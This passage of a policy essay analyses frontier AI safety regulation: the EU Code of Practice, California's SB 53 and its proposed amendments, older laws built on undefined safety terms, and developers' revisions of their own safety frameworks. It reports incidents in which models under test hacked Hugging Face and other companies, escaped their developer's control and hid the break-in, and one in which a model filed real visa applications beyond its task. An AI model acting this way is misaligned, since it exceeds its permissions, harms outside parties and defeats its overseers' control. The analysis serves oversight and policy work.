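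The Code requires every signatory to assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. California's list does not cover manipulation.

Measure 4.1 of the Code requires a signatory to decide what risk it will accept for each danger. It must define measurable tiers of risk, normally in terms of what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. The company must then explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, allow a safety margin, and justify its approach. Under Measure 4.2, it may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. It also sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model that gives its reasons for proceeding and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold.

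The Code requires considerably more than SB 53. Suppose a developer's unacceptable tier for cyber offence begins where a model completes half of a set of simulated break-ins without help. The developer chose both the simulations and the figure of one half, and a competitor may choose differently. Because the Code requires criteria but doesn't supply any, the developer must argue to the regulator that its own are good enough.

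*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) criticises the Code for leaving developers discretion over what counts as an adequate justification and how much to justify. One example comes from OpenAI's published report on its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal during a test of the model's abilities could mean either that it can't do the task or that it can but was trained to decline. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which risks overestimating the model's ability but avoids missing a dangerous one. The choice is sensible, but Martino Lena points out that the report doesn't identify it as a choice about which error to prefer, and that no rule requires OpenAI to do so. The paper proposes that the regulator keep a public list of the points at which developers make such judgements, so that officials can compare companies.

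The Code sets out detailed conditions for testing. Evaluators should have adequate access to the model, including versions with few safeguards where these exist, and the Code recommends giving them at least 20 business days before release. A signatory should also bring in independent outside evaluators for each new frontier model, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer". Here the Code uses "safe" to compare one model with another, so it doesn't have to specify how safe a model must be.

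Signatories have followed the Code since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce the underlying duties until August 2, 2026. Since then, according to Martino Lena, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Under Article 93 of the Act, these can include restricting a model or withdrawing it from the market. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

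These powers are much stronger than California's, but they do not create a licensing system, because a developer can release its model without waiting for the Office to approve its reasons. Under Article 93, the Office can order extra safeguards based on its own evaluation only if that evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. To do so, the Office must produce evidence of danger, whereas a licensing law would require the developer to produce evidence of safety.

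### The Hugging Face incident under two sets of rules

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed the incident described above, in which two models under internal test broke into Hugging Face's systems. State officials said the incident fell below the reporting threshold in SB 53, California's reporting law, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

SB 53 recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

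- **Tampering with a model's weights.** Somebody must have gained unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, altered them or taken them, with death or bodily injury as a result. Here the intrusion was into another company's systems, and it injured nobody.
- **Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.** The models' conduct fits the definition of catastrophic risk well, since they carried out a cyberattack and evaded their developer's control. The damage does not fit, because it came nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion.
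- **Loss of control "causing death or bodily injury".** OpenAI did lose control of the models. The five quoted words put the incident outside the category.
- **Deception of the developer.** A model must have used deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a manner that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The category for deception is the only one that requires no actual harm, and it is the hardest to apply. It excludes behaviour in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". The escape happened during an evaluation, but that doesn't mean OpenAI had designed the evaluation to provoke deception. The agents did conceal the break-in, but the act gives no measure for deciding whether they were deceiving OpenAI in particular, or whether this showed a *materially* increased risk. A reasonable official could probably have answered either way.

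OpenAI clearly owed no report under the precise parts of the definition, but whether it owed one under the vague part is debatable. This is a reason to doubt that reporting laws mainly need more precise terms. "Death or bodily injury" is about as precise as statutory language gets, and that wording excluded a serious event from the reporting system.

The words were added late. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists changes made to SB 53 to address opponents' concerns before the committee's hearing on September 11, 2025. One reduced certain categories of incident "to those that actually result in harm", which fits the limits now attached to weights and to loss of control. Without its limit, the category for loss of control would almost certainly have covered the Hugging Face incident. Other changes dropped independent audits that were to start in 2030, cut the maximum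 fine from $10 million to $1 million, and protected false statements made reasonably and in good faith. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, blames Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of his broader bill, according to Pho. The committee's list suggests that bargaining over SB 53 also played a large part.

The act's other duties helped little. A developer must issue a transparency report when it deploys a model, but SB 53's definition of "deploy" excludes giving outsiders access mainly for development or evaluation. A model being tested internally is even further from deployment. The quarterly summaries do cover internal use, including the risk that a model will circumvent oversight, but they describe assessments the company has already made, go to the state in confidence, and are not meant to alert anyone to a particular event.

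OpenAI did notify the EU, but it is unclear whether it had to. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably leaves out the Hugging Face intrusion. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding.

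A developer may also be able to argue from the models' status, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which Kodama and Chen quote, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

The Code of Practice is much clearer. It gives signatories, including OpenAI, five days to report a "serious cybersecurity breach", even if no one is hurt. The results in California and the EU differ largely because California's statute lacks this category of incident, which appears in the voluntary code and in non-binding guidance.

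Under the Code, a signatory must also follow its initial notice with updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and with a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must include the chain of events, a root cause analysis and the corrective measures. In October, according to Fischer and Presta, the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It did not need a definition of "safe" to do this, because a regulator can tell that an incident report is incomplete without deciding whether the model was acceptable.

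The think tank GovAI sees gaps in both regimes. Its *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the EU does not require an independent investigation or require developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry. OpenAI voluntarily allowed an outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident, but it was limited in scope and left important questions unanswered. GovAI also observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that were broken into, and the developers' own disclosures, rather than from mandatory reports.

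Companies chose when to disclose incidents where the law did not set the timing. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and sent the notice to a general public inbox. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked for comment. Fischer and Presta judge that no breakout so far has clearly met the states' definition of a critical safety incident.

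### Proposed amendments

OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, was the first large developer to ask for a stronger version. In August 2026 it proposed requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to cover conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. Because of the word "could", such conduct would be covered even if it caused no harm. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. An expert quoted in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) suggested that the request might also protect the company's lead, since smaller competitors would find such controls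 harder to afford.

OpenAI's wording fits the incident that prompted it but may not cover others. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes tests in May and August 2026 in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. OpenAI's definition would probably not cover this, because the model does not seem to have exposed confidential information. Voluntary federal guidance from October probably would, because its definition of a "control incident" covers significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's controls, even if they affect no outsiders.

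GovAI proposes extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also proposes requiring independent investigation of sufficiently serious cases, specifying what data developers must preserve, and testing legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Lawmakers would have to define a near miss. The federal guidance offers one definition, an event that created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident. Applying this definition requires judgement, but a company can do so without knowing how many people might have died.

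Newsom took up several of these ideas. On September 18, 2026, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked for recommendations on widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including the recent ones. It also asked about having outsiders verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers file.

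The verifiers would be "independent verification organizations", a new kind of body that California had created by statute earlier that month. *SB 813*, the legislative analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, calls them "super-auditors" that can assess whether a model goes beyond minimum compliance. Under the order, the state has until May 1, 2027 to publish the criteria for becoming one. Verification would follow standards that one of these organisations considers adequate. California may therefore have criteria for approving the verifiers well before it has any for the models, and private bodies could largely decide what is safe enough.

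The recommendations went further than the order. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced proposals under which the state, "not companies themselves", would set baseline standards, with independent testing through training, development and release. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI. The announcement gives no pass marks, but if the baseline standards included them, California would be making the fourth demand, for a demonstration.

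The advocacy group ARI had wanted something similar at the federal level. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that agencies should be able to set and enforce standards, and that developers should have a duty not to release models posing "unreasonable catastrophic risks". Such a duty would forbid a company from releasing a model after publishing an alarming assessment of it, which SB 53 now permits. A court or an agency would have to decide what "unreasonable" means.

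Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on December 7, 2026. In *RTFB*, the writer Mowshowitz (2026) says the bill would rebuild SB 53 around evaluators embedded in the companies and toughen enforcement. It would lower the computing threshold to the EU's 10<sup>25</sup> operations and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. A draft federal bill could block parts of California's plans for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

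## How older safety laws worked with undefined words

Lawmakers have often left an agency or a court to define the key word in a safety law, as ARI's proposed ban on "unreasonable" risks would. US law has required nuclear reactors to provide "adequate protection" since 1954 without defining the phrase, and British employers have had to do whatever is "reasonably practicable" for safety since 1974. So a legislature can demand proof of safety before anyone agrees on a definition. Whether this would work for frontier AI depends on how regulators and judges interpreted the older terms.

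### Rules and standards

A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule because the legislature decides in advance how fast is too fast, while a ban on driving at an "unreasonable" speed is a standard because a judge decides afterwards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) defines the difference by this timing alone. Complexity is a separate matter, since a rule may be one line long or have a hundred exceptions.

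Rules usually cost more to write than standards, because lawmakers have to study the problem before anybody acts. Standards cost more to obey and apply, because each person has to predict what a court will decide, and the court then has to decide it. Suppose a rule costs $10 million more to write than a standard but saves $10,000 in legal advice and court time at each use. The rule pays for itself after 1,000 uses. Rules therefore suit common, similar acts, while standards suit rare, varied ones. Kaplow adds that when people can find out cheaply what a rule requires, they are more likely to comply with it than with a standard whose content is decided later.

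By this reasoning, frontier AI looks like a case for standards. Only about five laboratories build frontier models, their models differ, and they can afford lawyers. A good rule would also be hard to write. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, points to the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation. But a standard works poorly here if it gets its content only from the first court case, because that case could follow a catastrophe. An agency can reduce this problem by turning the standard into more specific requirements before anything goes wrong.

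### When a law is too vague to enforce

US courts can strike down a law as "void for vagueness" under the Constitution's guarantee of due process. The Congressional Research Service's *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law* (2025) explains that a law must give ordinary people fair notice of what it prohibits and must not encourage arbitrary enforcement. The Supreme Court has called the second requirement the more important. Courts have struck down bans on gathering on sidewalks in a manner "annoying" to passers-by and on "unjust or unreasonable" charges for necessities.

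Such rulings are uncommon. Courts presume that an act of Congress is valid, and they tolerate more imprecision in civil laws than in criminal ones. Laws that use "reasonable" usually survive because courts apply the word to what a person actually did, with earlier cases as a guide. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a provision that lengthened sentences for people whose earlier crimes involved a "serious potential risk" of injury. The Court objected mainly to making judges estimate the risk in an imagined typical version of the crime. The majority did not doubt that laws can apply a phrase such as "substantial risk" to real conduct.

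A California law on children's online privacy is the closest recent parallel to a duty to prove a model safe. It barred businesses from using a child's data in ways "materially detrimental" to the child's health or well-being. It also barred several other uses of data unless the business could "demonstrate a compelling reason" that they were in the best interests of children. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), the Ninth Circuit left these provisions blocked as probably too vague. The judges accepted that "best interests" is clear enough in a custody dispute, where the court has one child and a full record, but a business would have to decide in advance what the term meant for every child who might use its service. It would also have to consider possible harms ranging from financial exploitation to lost sleep and hurt feelings.

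The state argued that the ban on detrimental uses covered only businesses that knew, or had reason to know, of the harm. The judges replied that this did not help when the harm itself was unclear.

A law that fined developers for failing to "demonstrate that the model is safe", without further guidance, would share these faults. Developers would have to make a forecast about millions of users without knowing whether "safe" covers unfair hiring as well as biological weapons. Adding "reasonable" might help, since the trial court in the same litigation rejected a vagueness challenge to a duty to estimate users' ages with a "reasonable level of certainty".

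Naming the harms would help too, but might not protect the law in every case. The Congressional Research Service describes a ban on drugs "substantially similar" to listed ones, which a court found too vague to apply to defendants whose substance scientists disagreed about. A developer could make a similar argument if experts disagreed about whether its model was dangerous.

Fair notice would matter less under a licensing law, because a company that needs approval before release learns the regulator's answer before it can break the law. The greater risk would be arbitrary treatment, since an official with no test to apply could approve one company's model and refuse its rival's. Legislatures can reduce that risk by listing the factors an official must consider and giving companies a right of appeal.

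### "Reasonable care" in SB 1047

The first version of SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024, came close to demanding proof of safety. A developer could escape most of the bill's duties only by determining that it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability. A later version required "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risks of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. In August 2024 the legislature changed this to "reasonable care", the ordinary test for negligence.

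Senator Wiener and other supporters argued that courts knew how to apply reasonable care and that developers already owed such a duty under tort law. Critics objected that frontier AI had no settled practice like the one surgeons can look to, so nobody knew what careful development of a frontier model involved.

A 1932 US case described in *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) partly answers the critics. The court found a tugboat's owner negligent because the boat had no working radio receiver, even though tugs commonly went without one. A radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. Courts can therefore find a company careless even when it follows the usual practice of its industry. Kierans and colleagues infer that voluntary guidance, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, may already carry legal weight.

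But the judges in the tugboat case could estimate the price of a radio and knew that the crew would have heard a storm warning on it. It is much harder to say whether another month of testing would have prevented an AI catastrophe. SB 1047 gave courts some help by directing them to consider the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar companies, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. A judge could have applied these factors, although none of them set a minimum standard.

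The veto is weak evidence that "reasonable care" was unworkable, because Newsom objected mainly that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings.

### Lawsuits against AI laws

Nobody appears to have challenged SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315 as vague. The closest case concerns AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. xAI challenged that law in December 2025. Judge Jesus Bernal declined to suspend it, according to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He conceded that "high-level summary" might be unclear on its own, but the statute follows the phrase with a list of twelve topics. xAI also objected that the law did not define "dataset", although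 the company used the word without difficulty in its own complaint.

The ruling was preliminary. A fuller record could change the result, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). Sokhansanj notes in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI that OpenAI and Anthropic posted their summaries and did not sue.

Free-speech challenges may threaten reporting laws more than vagueness challenges do. Judge Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on free-speech grounds, and the case is now on appeal. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling could affect the transparency duties in SB 53, SB 315 and the RAISE Act. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief in the appeal in July. The brief argues that transparency laws help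 people make informed decisions, according to the institute's summary, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

xAI also sued over Colorado's AI Act, which required "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Baker Botts' *xAI sues to enjoin Colorado's AI Act before June 30 effective date* reports the company's argument that undefined terms invited arbitrary enforcement. One of the terms it attacked was "historical discrimination", according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. The argument never got a ruling. Under an agreed court order of April 2026, described in McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*, xAI held back its full request for an injunction while the state wrote new rules or a new law. The state then replaced the act with one that takes effect in January 2027, as LawFuel's *Colorado’s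 AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) recounts.

California's attorney general has sued OpenAI using "public nuisance", an open-ended legal term much older than "AI safety". Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public. If the state wins, a court will have held a frontier developer to a duty that contains no definition of AI safety.

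### Five precedents

Legislators and regulators left a central word or phrase open in each of these five laws:

| Undefined words | Who gave them content | Test or number that resulted | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Adequate protection" (US Atomic Energy Act, 1954) | Nuclear regulators | Engineering requirements, later joined by a goal of adding at most 0.1 percent to certain risks of death | 32 years to the goal |
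| "Extremely improbable" (US aircraft rules, 1970) | The aviation regulator, drawing on accident records | About one catastrophic failure of a given kind in a billion flight hours | At most 18 years |
| "Safe" (US Occupational Safety and Health Act, 1970) | The Supreme Court, then the workplace regulator | A "significant risk", with one death per 1,000 workers as a guide | 10 years to the test |
| "So far as is reasonably practicable" (UK Health and Safety at Work Act, 1974) | Judges, then the safety regulator | Take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk | Judges had set the test in 1949; numbers followed in 1988 |
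| "Safely" (UK Automated Vehicles Act, 2024) | Parliament in outline, a minister in detail | At least as safe as careful and competent human drivers | Outline in the act, detail to follow |

### Reactors and aircraft

Under the Atomic Energy Act, the regulator may license a reactor only if it finds that the reactor will provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The applicant submits a safety analysis for the regulator's staff to review. For decades, staff judged these analyses mainly against engineering requirements, such as emergency cooling and a building strong enough to contain the steam from a broken pipe. The regulator presumes that a plant meeting its requirements gives adequate protection. About a hundred US reactors were running by the time the regulator put numbers on its safety goals.

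After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission urged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to state its safety philosophy. In a 1986 policy, the NRC set a goal that a reactor add no more than 0.1 percent to the average nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death. The risk from all other accidents was then about 5 in 10,000 a year, so a reactor could add at most 5 in 10 million. The NRC set the same percentage for deaths from cancer.

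The NRC did not make these goals a condition for individual licences or adopt them as the definition of "adequate protection". In 1989 a federal appeals court let it continue to decide case by case what protection was adequate. This practice is the strongest counterexample to the claim that a law can't demand a showing of safety without a settled criterion, though it doesn't prove that every such showing was sound. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found serious problems had persisted in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster despite formal compliance.

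Aviation has the best-known number. Since 1970, US rules have required any failure that would prevent an airliner from continuing to fly and landing safely to be "extremely improbable". In guidance issued in 1988, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) put this at about one in a billion per flight hour. The reasoning started from accident records:

1. Serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours.
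2. Failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one in ten million hours.
3. An airliner might have around 100 possible catastrophic failures, so each one could have a hundredth of that total, or one in a billion hours.

Nobody can confirm such a rate with test flights, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of parts. If each of two independent systems fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. The calculation is reliable only if its assumptions are correct. Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX assumed that pilots would respond within seconds if a flight-control program activated by mistake. The program activated by mistake before two crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people.

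The FAA's guidance made an exception for software, because nobody could estimate how many errors remained after testing. Software developers instead follow a process standard, now called DO-178C, which requires documentation and traceability throughout the software's life, according to Kierans and colleagues. So even in aviation, known for its one-in-a-billion figure, the regulator accepts evidence about how engineers built and checked the software instead of a measured failure rate.

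### Workplaces

The US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 authorises standards reasonably necessary for "safe or healthful" workplaces. In 1978 the regulator, OSHA, cut the limit for benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million of air to 1. It had not estimated how many deaths the change would prevent. Its policy was to set limits for cancer-causing chemicals as low as industry could feasibly achieve, because it assumed that no level was known to be safe.

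The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). In the main opinion, four of the nine justices held that "safe" does not mean free of risk, and that OSHA first had to show that the existing exposure posed a "significant risk". They wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly be insignificant, while a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from benzene fumes might well be significant. They left OSHA to judge the risks between those figures, and the agency has since used one in a thousand over a working life as a guide.

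In 1987, OSHA estimated that a working lifetime of exposure at the old limit would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, compared with about 10 at 1 part per million, and it again set that as the new limit. The Court's test led to a better-supported rule, but workers remained under the old limit for nine more years.

The Court also put the burden on the regulator to prove that workplaces were *unsafe*, even though the act used the word "safe". A legislature that wants companies to prove safety therefore has to write that requirement into the law.

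Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act requires employers to ensure their workers' safety "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under section 40, an employer charged with breaching that duty must prove, though only on the balance of probabilities, that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The Court of Appeal upheld this arrangement in 2002, partly because employers are well placed to know what they could have done.

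The act does not define "reasonably practicable", but judges had already interpreted the phrase in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), after an unsupported section of a mine roadway collapsed and killed a worker. The judges weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. An employer may omit a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace regulator, first published risk figures in 1988, for nuclear power stations, and extended the approach to other industries in 2001. It treats a yearly risk of death above about one in 1,000 as unacceptable for workers, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. These figures guide officials but do not replace the courts' test, so for half a century British companies have had to prove in court, without a statutory threshold, that they took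 every reasonable precaution. This is easier to prove than that nobody was in danger.

### Self-driving vehicles

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is the only one of the five laws written with AI in mind. A vehicle qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel "safely and legally" without a person controlling or monitoring it. The act's definition of "safely" is nearly circular: "to an acceptably safe standard". The act also requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles after consulting businesses, road users and road safety groups.

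Parliament limited the minister's discretion by requiring the principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. British courts already judge careless driving by comparison with a competent and careful driver. The comparison still leaves many questions open, such as whether a vehicle passes if it has fewer crashes in total but hits more cyclists. The government began gathering evidence on the principles in June 2025 and planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

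The act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information about its vehicles or to give false safety information. Officials can enforce this rule without first defining "acceptably safe".

### What carries over to frontier AI

The legal technique carries over well to frontier AI. A legislature can name a goal, give an agency or a court the authority to interpret it, and expect a more exact test later. Researchers disagree about how much else carries over. Kierans and colleagues describe one group that would apply the controls of older industries to frontier AI with minor changes, and another that would choose a different legal tool for each type of harm. The older regulators also had several things that an AI regulator lacks.

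Older safety regulators had records of failures, or at least of failing parts. The FAA started from accident rates, and OSHA had studies of leukaemia among exposed workers. Meltdowns were too rare to calculate a rate from, so nuclear engineers estimated their likelihood from the failure rates of pumps and valves. Frontier AI has no record of catastrophes, and nobody has comparable failure rates for the components of a language model. Aviation software is a closer precedent, because its regulator also had no failure rate to use. But the aviation software standard, DO-178C, lets reviewers trace each piece of code to a written requirement, and nobody can do that for billions of numerical weights learned from data.

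Aircraft designs are also stable. The FAA approves a design, the manufacturer needs further approval for major changes, and many nearly identical planes then build up flight hours. AI developers replace their leading models within months and may change the tools and safeguards around a model after release. A regulator that took 32 years to set a number, as the nuclear regulators did, would be far too late. Kierans and colleagues cite evidence that hazard analysis methods from aviation and medicine find problems in machine-learning systems, but that these methods need continuous monitoring after release to remain workable.

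A reactor generates power at one site, and a British self-driving authorisation must specify where and in what circumstances the vehicle may drive itself. A general-purpose model has no such limits. The benzene case suggests a solution. The regulator there decided what "safe" meant for one chemical at a time, and an AI regulator could do the same for one danger and one form of release at a time.

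Attackers are the biggest obstacle to applying the aviation calculation to AI models. The calculation multiplies small probabilities because independent parts rarely fail together by chance. But an attacker who gets past one of a model's safeguards may get past the next with the same trick, so multiplying the safeguards' failure rates would make the model look far safer than it is.

Nuclear regulators partly solve this problem with a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers a plant must be able to repel. The NRC specifies the attackers' weapons and skills, and stages mock assaults to test the guards. An AI regulator could likewise specify an attacker's skill, time and access to the model, and have testers simulate the attack. However, an armed assault affects only one reactor, while a trick that defeats a model's safeguards can spread online within hours and work on every copy.

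## How vague standards affect what developers do

Under the older safety laws, a regulator or a court eventually decided what the undefined words required. SB 53 leaves most of those decisions to the companies it regulates. A company might write itself an easy test, publish mainly flattering results, or drop a commitment once it becomes inconvenient. Cautious companies might do more than the law requires while others do the minimum, and outsiders might not be able to compare their reports.

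No frontier developer appears to work under a law that sets a fixed safety threshold, so researchers cannot compare how developers behave under vague laws and under precise ones. They have to rely on what companies publish and on what companies do when a new model comes close to a limit.

### Tests that developers set for themselves

If companies make their own tests easy, we would expect them to leave thresholds loose or undefined and to find reasons not to apply the firm ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, covering how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs its decisions. A framework scores 0 percent on a criterion it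 never mentions and 100 percent on one it meets to the highest standard. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. None gave a tolerance that combined the likelihood of a harm with its severity. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not state what probability of such harm it would accept. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as blocking 99 percent of attempts to get around them.

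These scores measure documents, and a company may be more careful than its framework suggests. The scoring also penalises phrases such as "may consider", so the low scores are partly a result of vague wording. SaferAI, the researchers' organisation, helped write G42's framework, which came third. But the finding about risk tolerance depends little on the scoring, since anyone can check whether a framework contains a probability.

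A firm threshold doesn't help much if the company decides when it applies. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes an unusually precise commitment xAI made in August 2025 not to deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent and argued that the commitment did not cover coding models. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent. The score alone can't show whether that reflects real improvement, training aimed at the test, or luck.

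Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that accuses several AI companies of breaking their own policies, so hers is a critic's account. Another of her examples is Google, which promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told the Midas Project that the update ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied, then added that it had run further safety evaluations. The jump clearly seems to be a "material increase", but under the framework Google decides whether it is.

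### What companies choose to disclose

Outsiders can't prove that a company hides its bad results without seeing those results, but they can check whether companies are more open about some subjects than others. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for what they had published about their leading models, from the training data to the effects on users. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

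The average fell partly because the 2025 index used new indicators and added companies such as xAI. But some companies also became more secretive. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published how much computing power it had used in training, but in 2025 it did not.

Most companies published evaluations of their models' abilities and risks, often without enough detail for others to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. Readers need this information to interpret the scores, because a model that has seen the questions can score well without having the ability being tested. The pattern is consistent with selective disclosure, although companies may also be protecting trade secrets.

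Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

### Commitments that companies revise

Under SB 53, developers can rewrite their frameworks as long as they publish the new version with a justification. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared twelve pairs of successive versions of companies' frameworks, commitment by commitment. A change counted as material if, for example, it altered a threshold or turned "must" into "may". Zhu then checked whether a reader could learn of each change from the company's account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post.

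Eight of the pairs came with such an account. Those eight pairs contained 392 material changes, and the accounts failed to identify 64 percent of them. For about half of the missed changes, the account mentioned the general type of commitment without explaining what had changed. For the rest, it did not indicate any change.

Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75 percent weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies also added 173 new commitments, so the frameworks did not necessarily get weaker overall. But the companies' accounts of the changes did not identify 70 percent of the weakenings, compared with 52 percent of the strengthenings. Google DeepMind, for instance, replaced a threshold of AI research "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" with "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and announced that it had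 "sharpened" its capability levels.

A version of Anthropic's model Claude did the first round of coding for this study, and Zhu settled the disputed cases without a second human coder. Codes from two other Claude models closely matched Zhu's on which changes were material, but less closely on whether a company had announced them. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, although the main patterns remained when the coder changed.

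The share of unidentified changes was 60 percent in revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67 percent in later ones. Three pairs before and five after are too few to show that the law made things worse, but there is also no sign that requiring a justification helped. Zhu proposes that laws also require a list of every material change and its direction, which a regulator could enforce without deciding what counts as safe.

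A company may weaken a commitment because it was a bad one. The timing of the change can help show whether the company instead dropped it because it had begun to constrain it. Stelling and colleagues mention a suggestive case involving xAI, whose draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on cyber evaluations, and in August it published a final framework without the thresholds.

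Anthropic changed its policy more openly. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. According to Gallagher, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. The company published long explanations of the new version, but Zhu found that these did not identify 58 of its 86 material changes.

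### Uneven caution and reports that are hard to compare

If vague duties let cautious companies do more and careless ones do less, companies under the same duty should behave very differently. Companies' safety frameworks do differ widely. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company combining the best provision from each framework would score 54 percent, three times the median. However, most of the frameworks began as voluntary commitments made in Seoul, so their differences provide little evidence of how companies respond to binding law.

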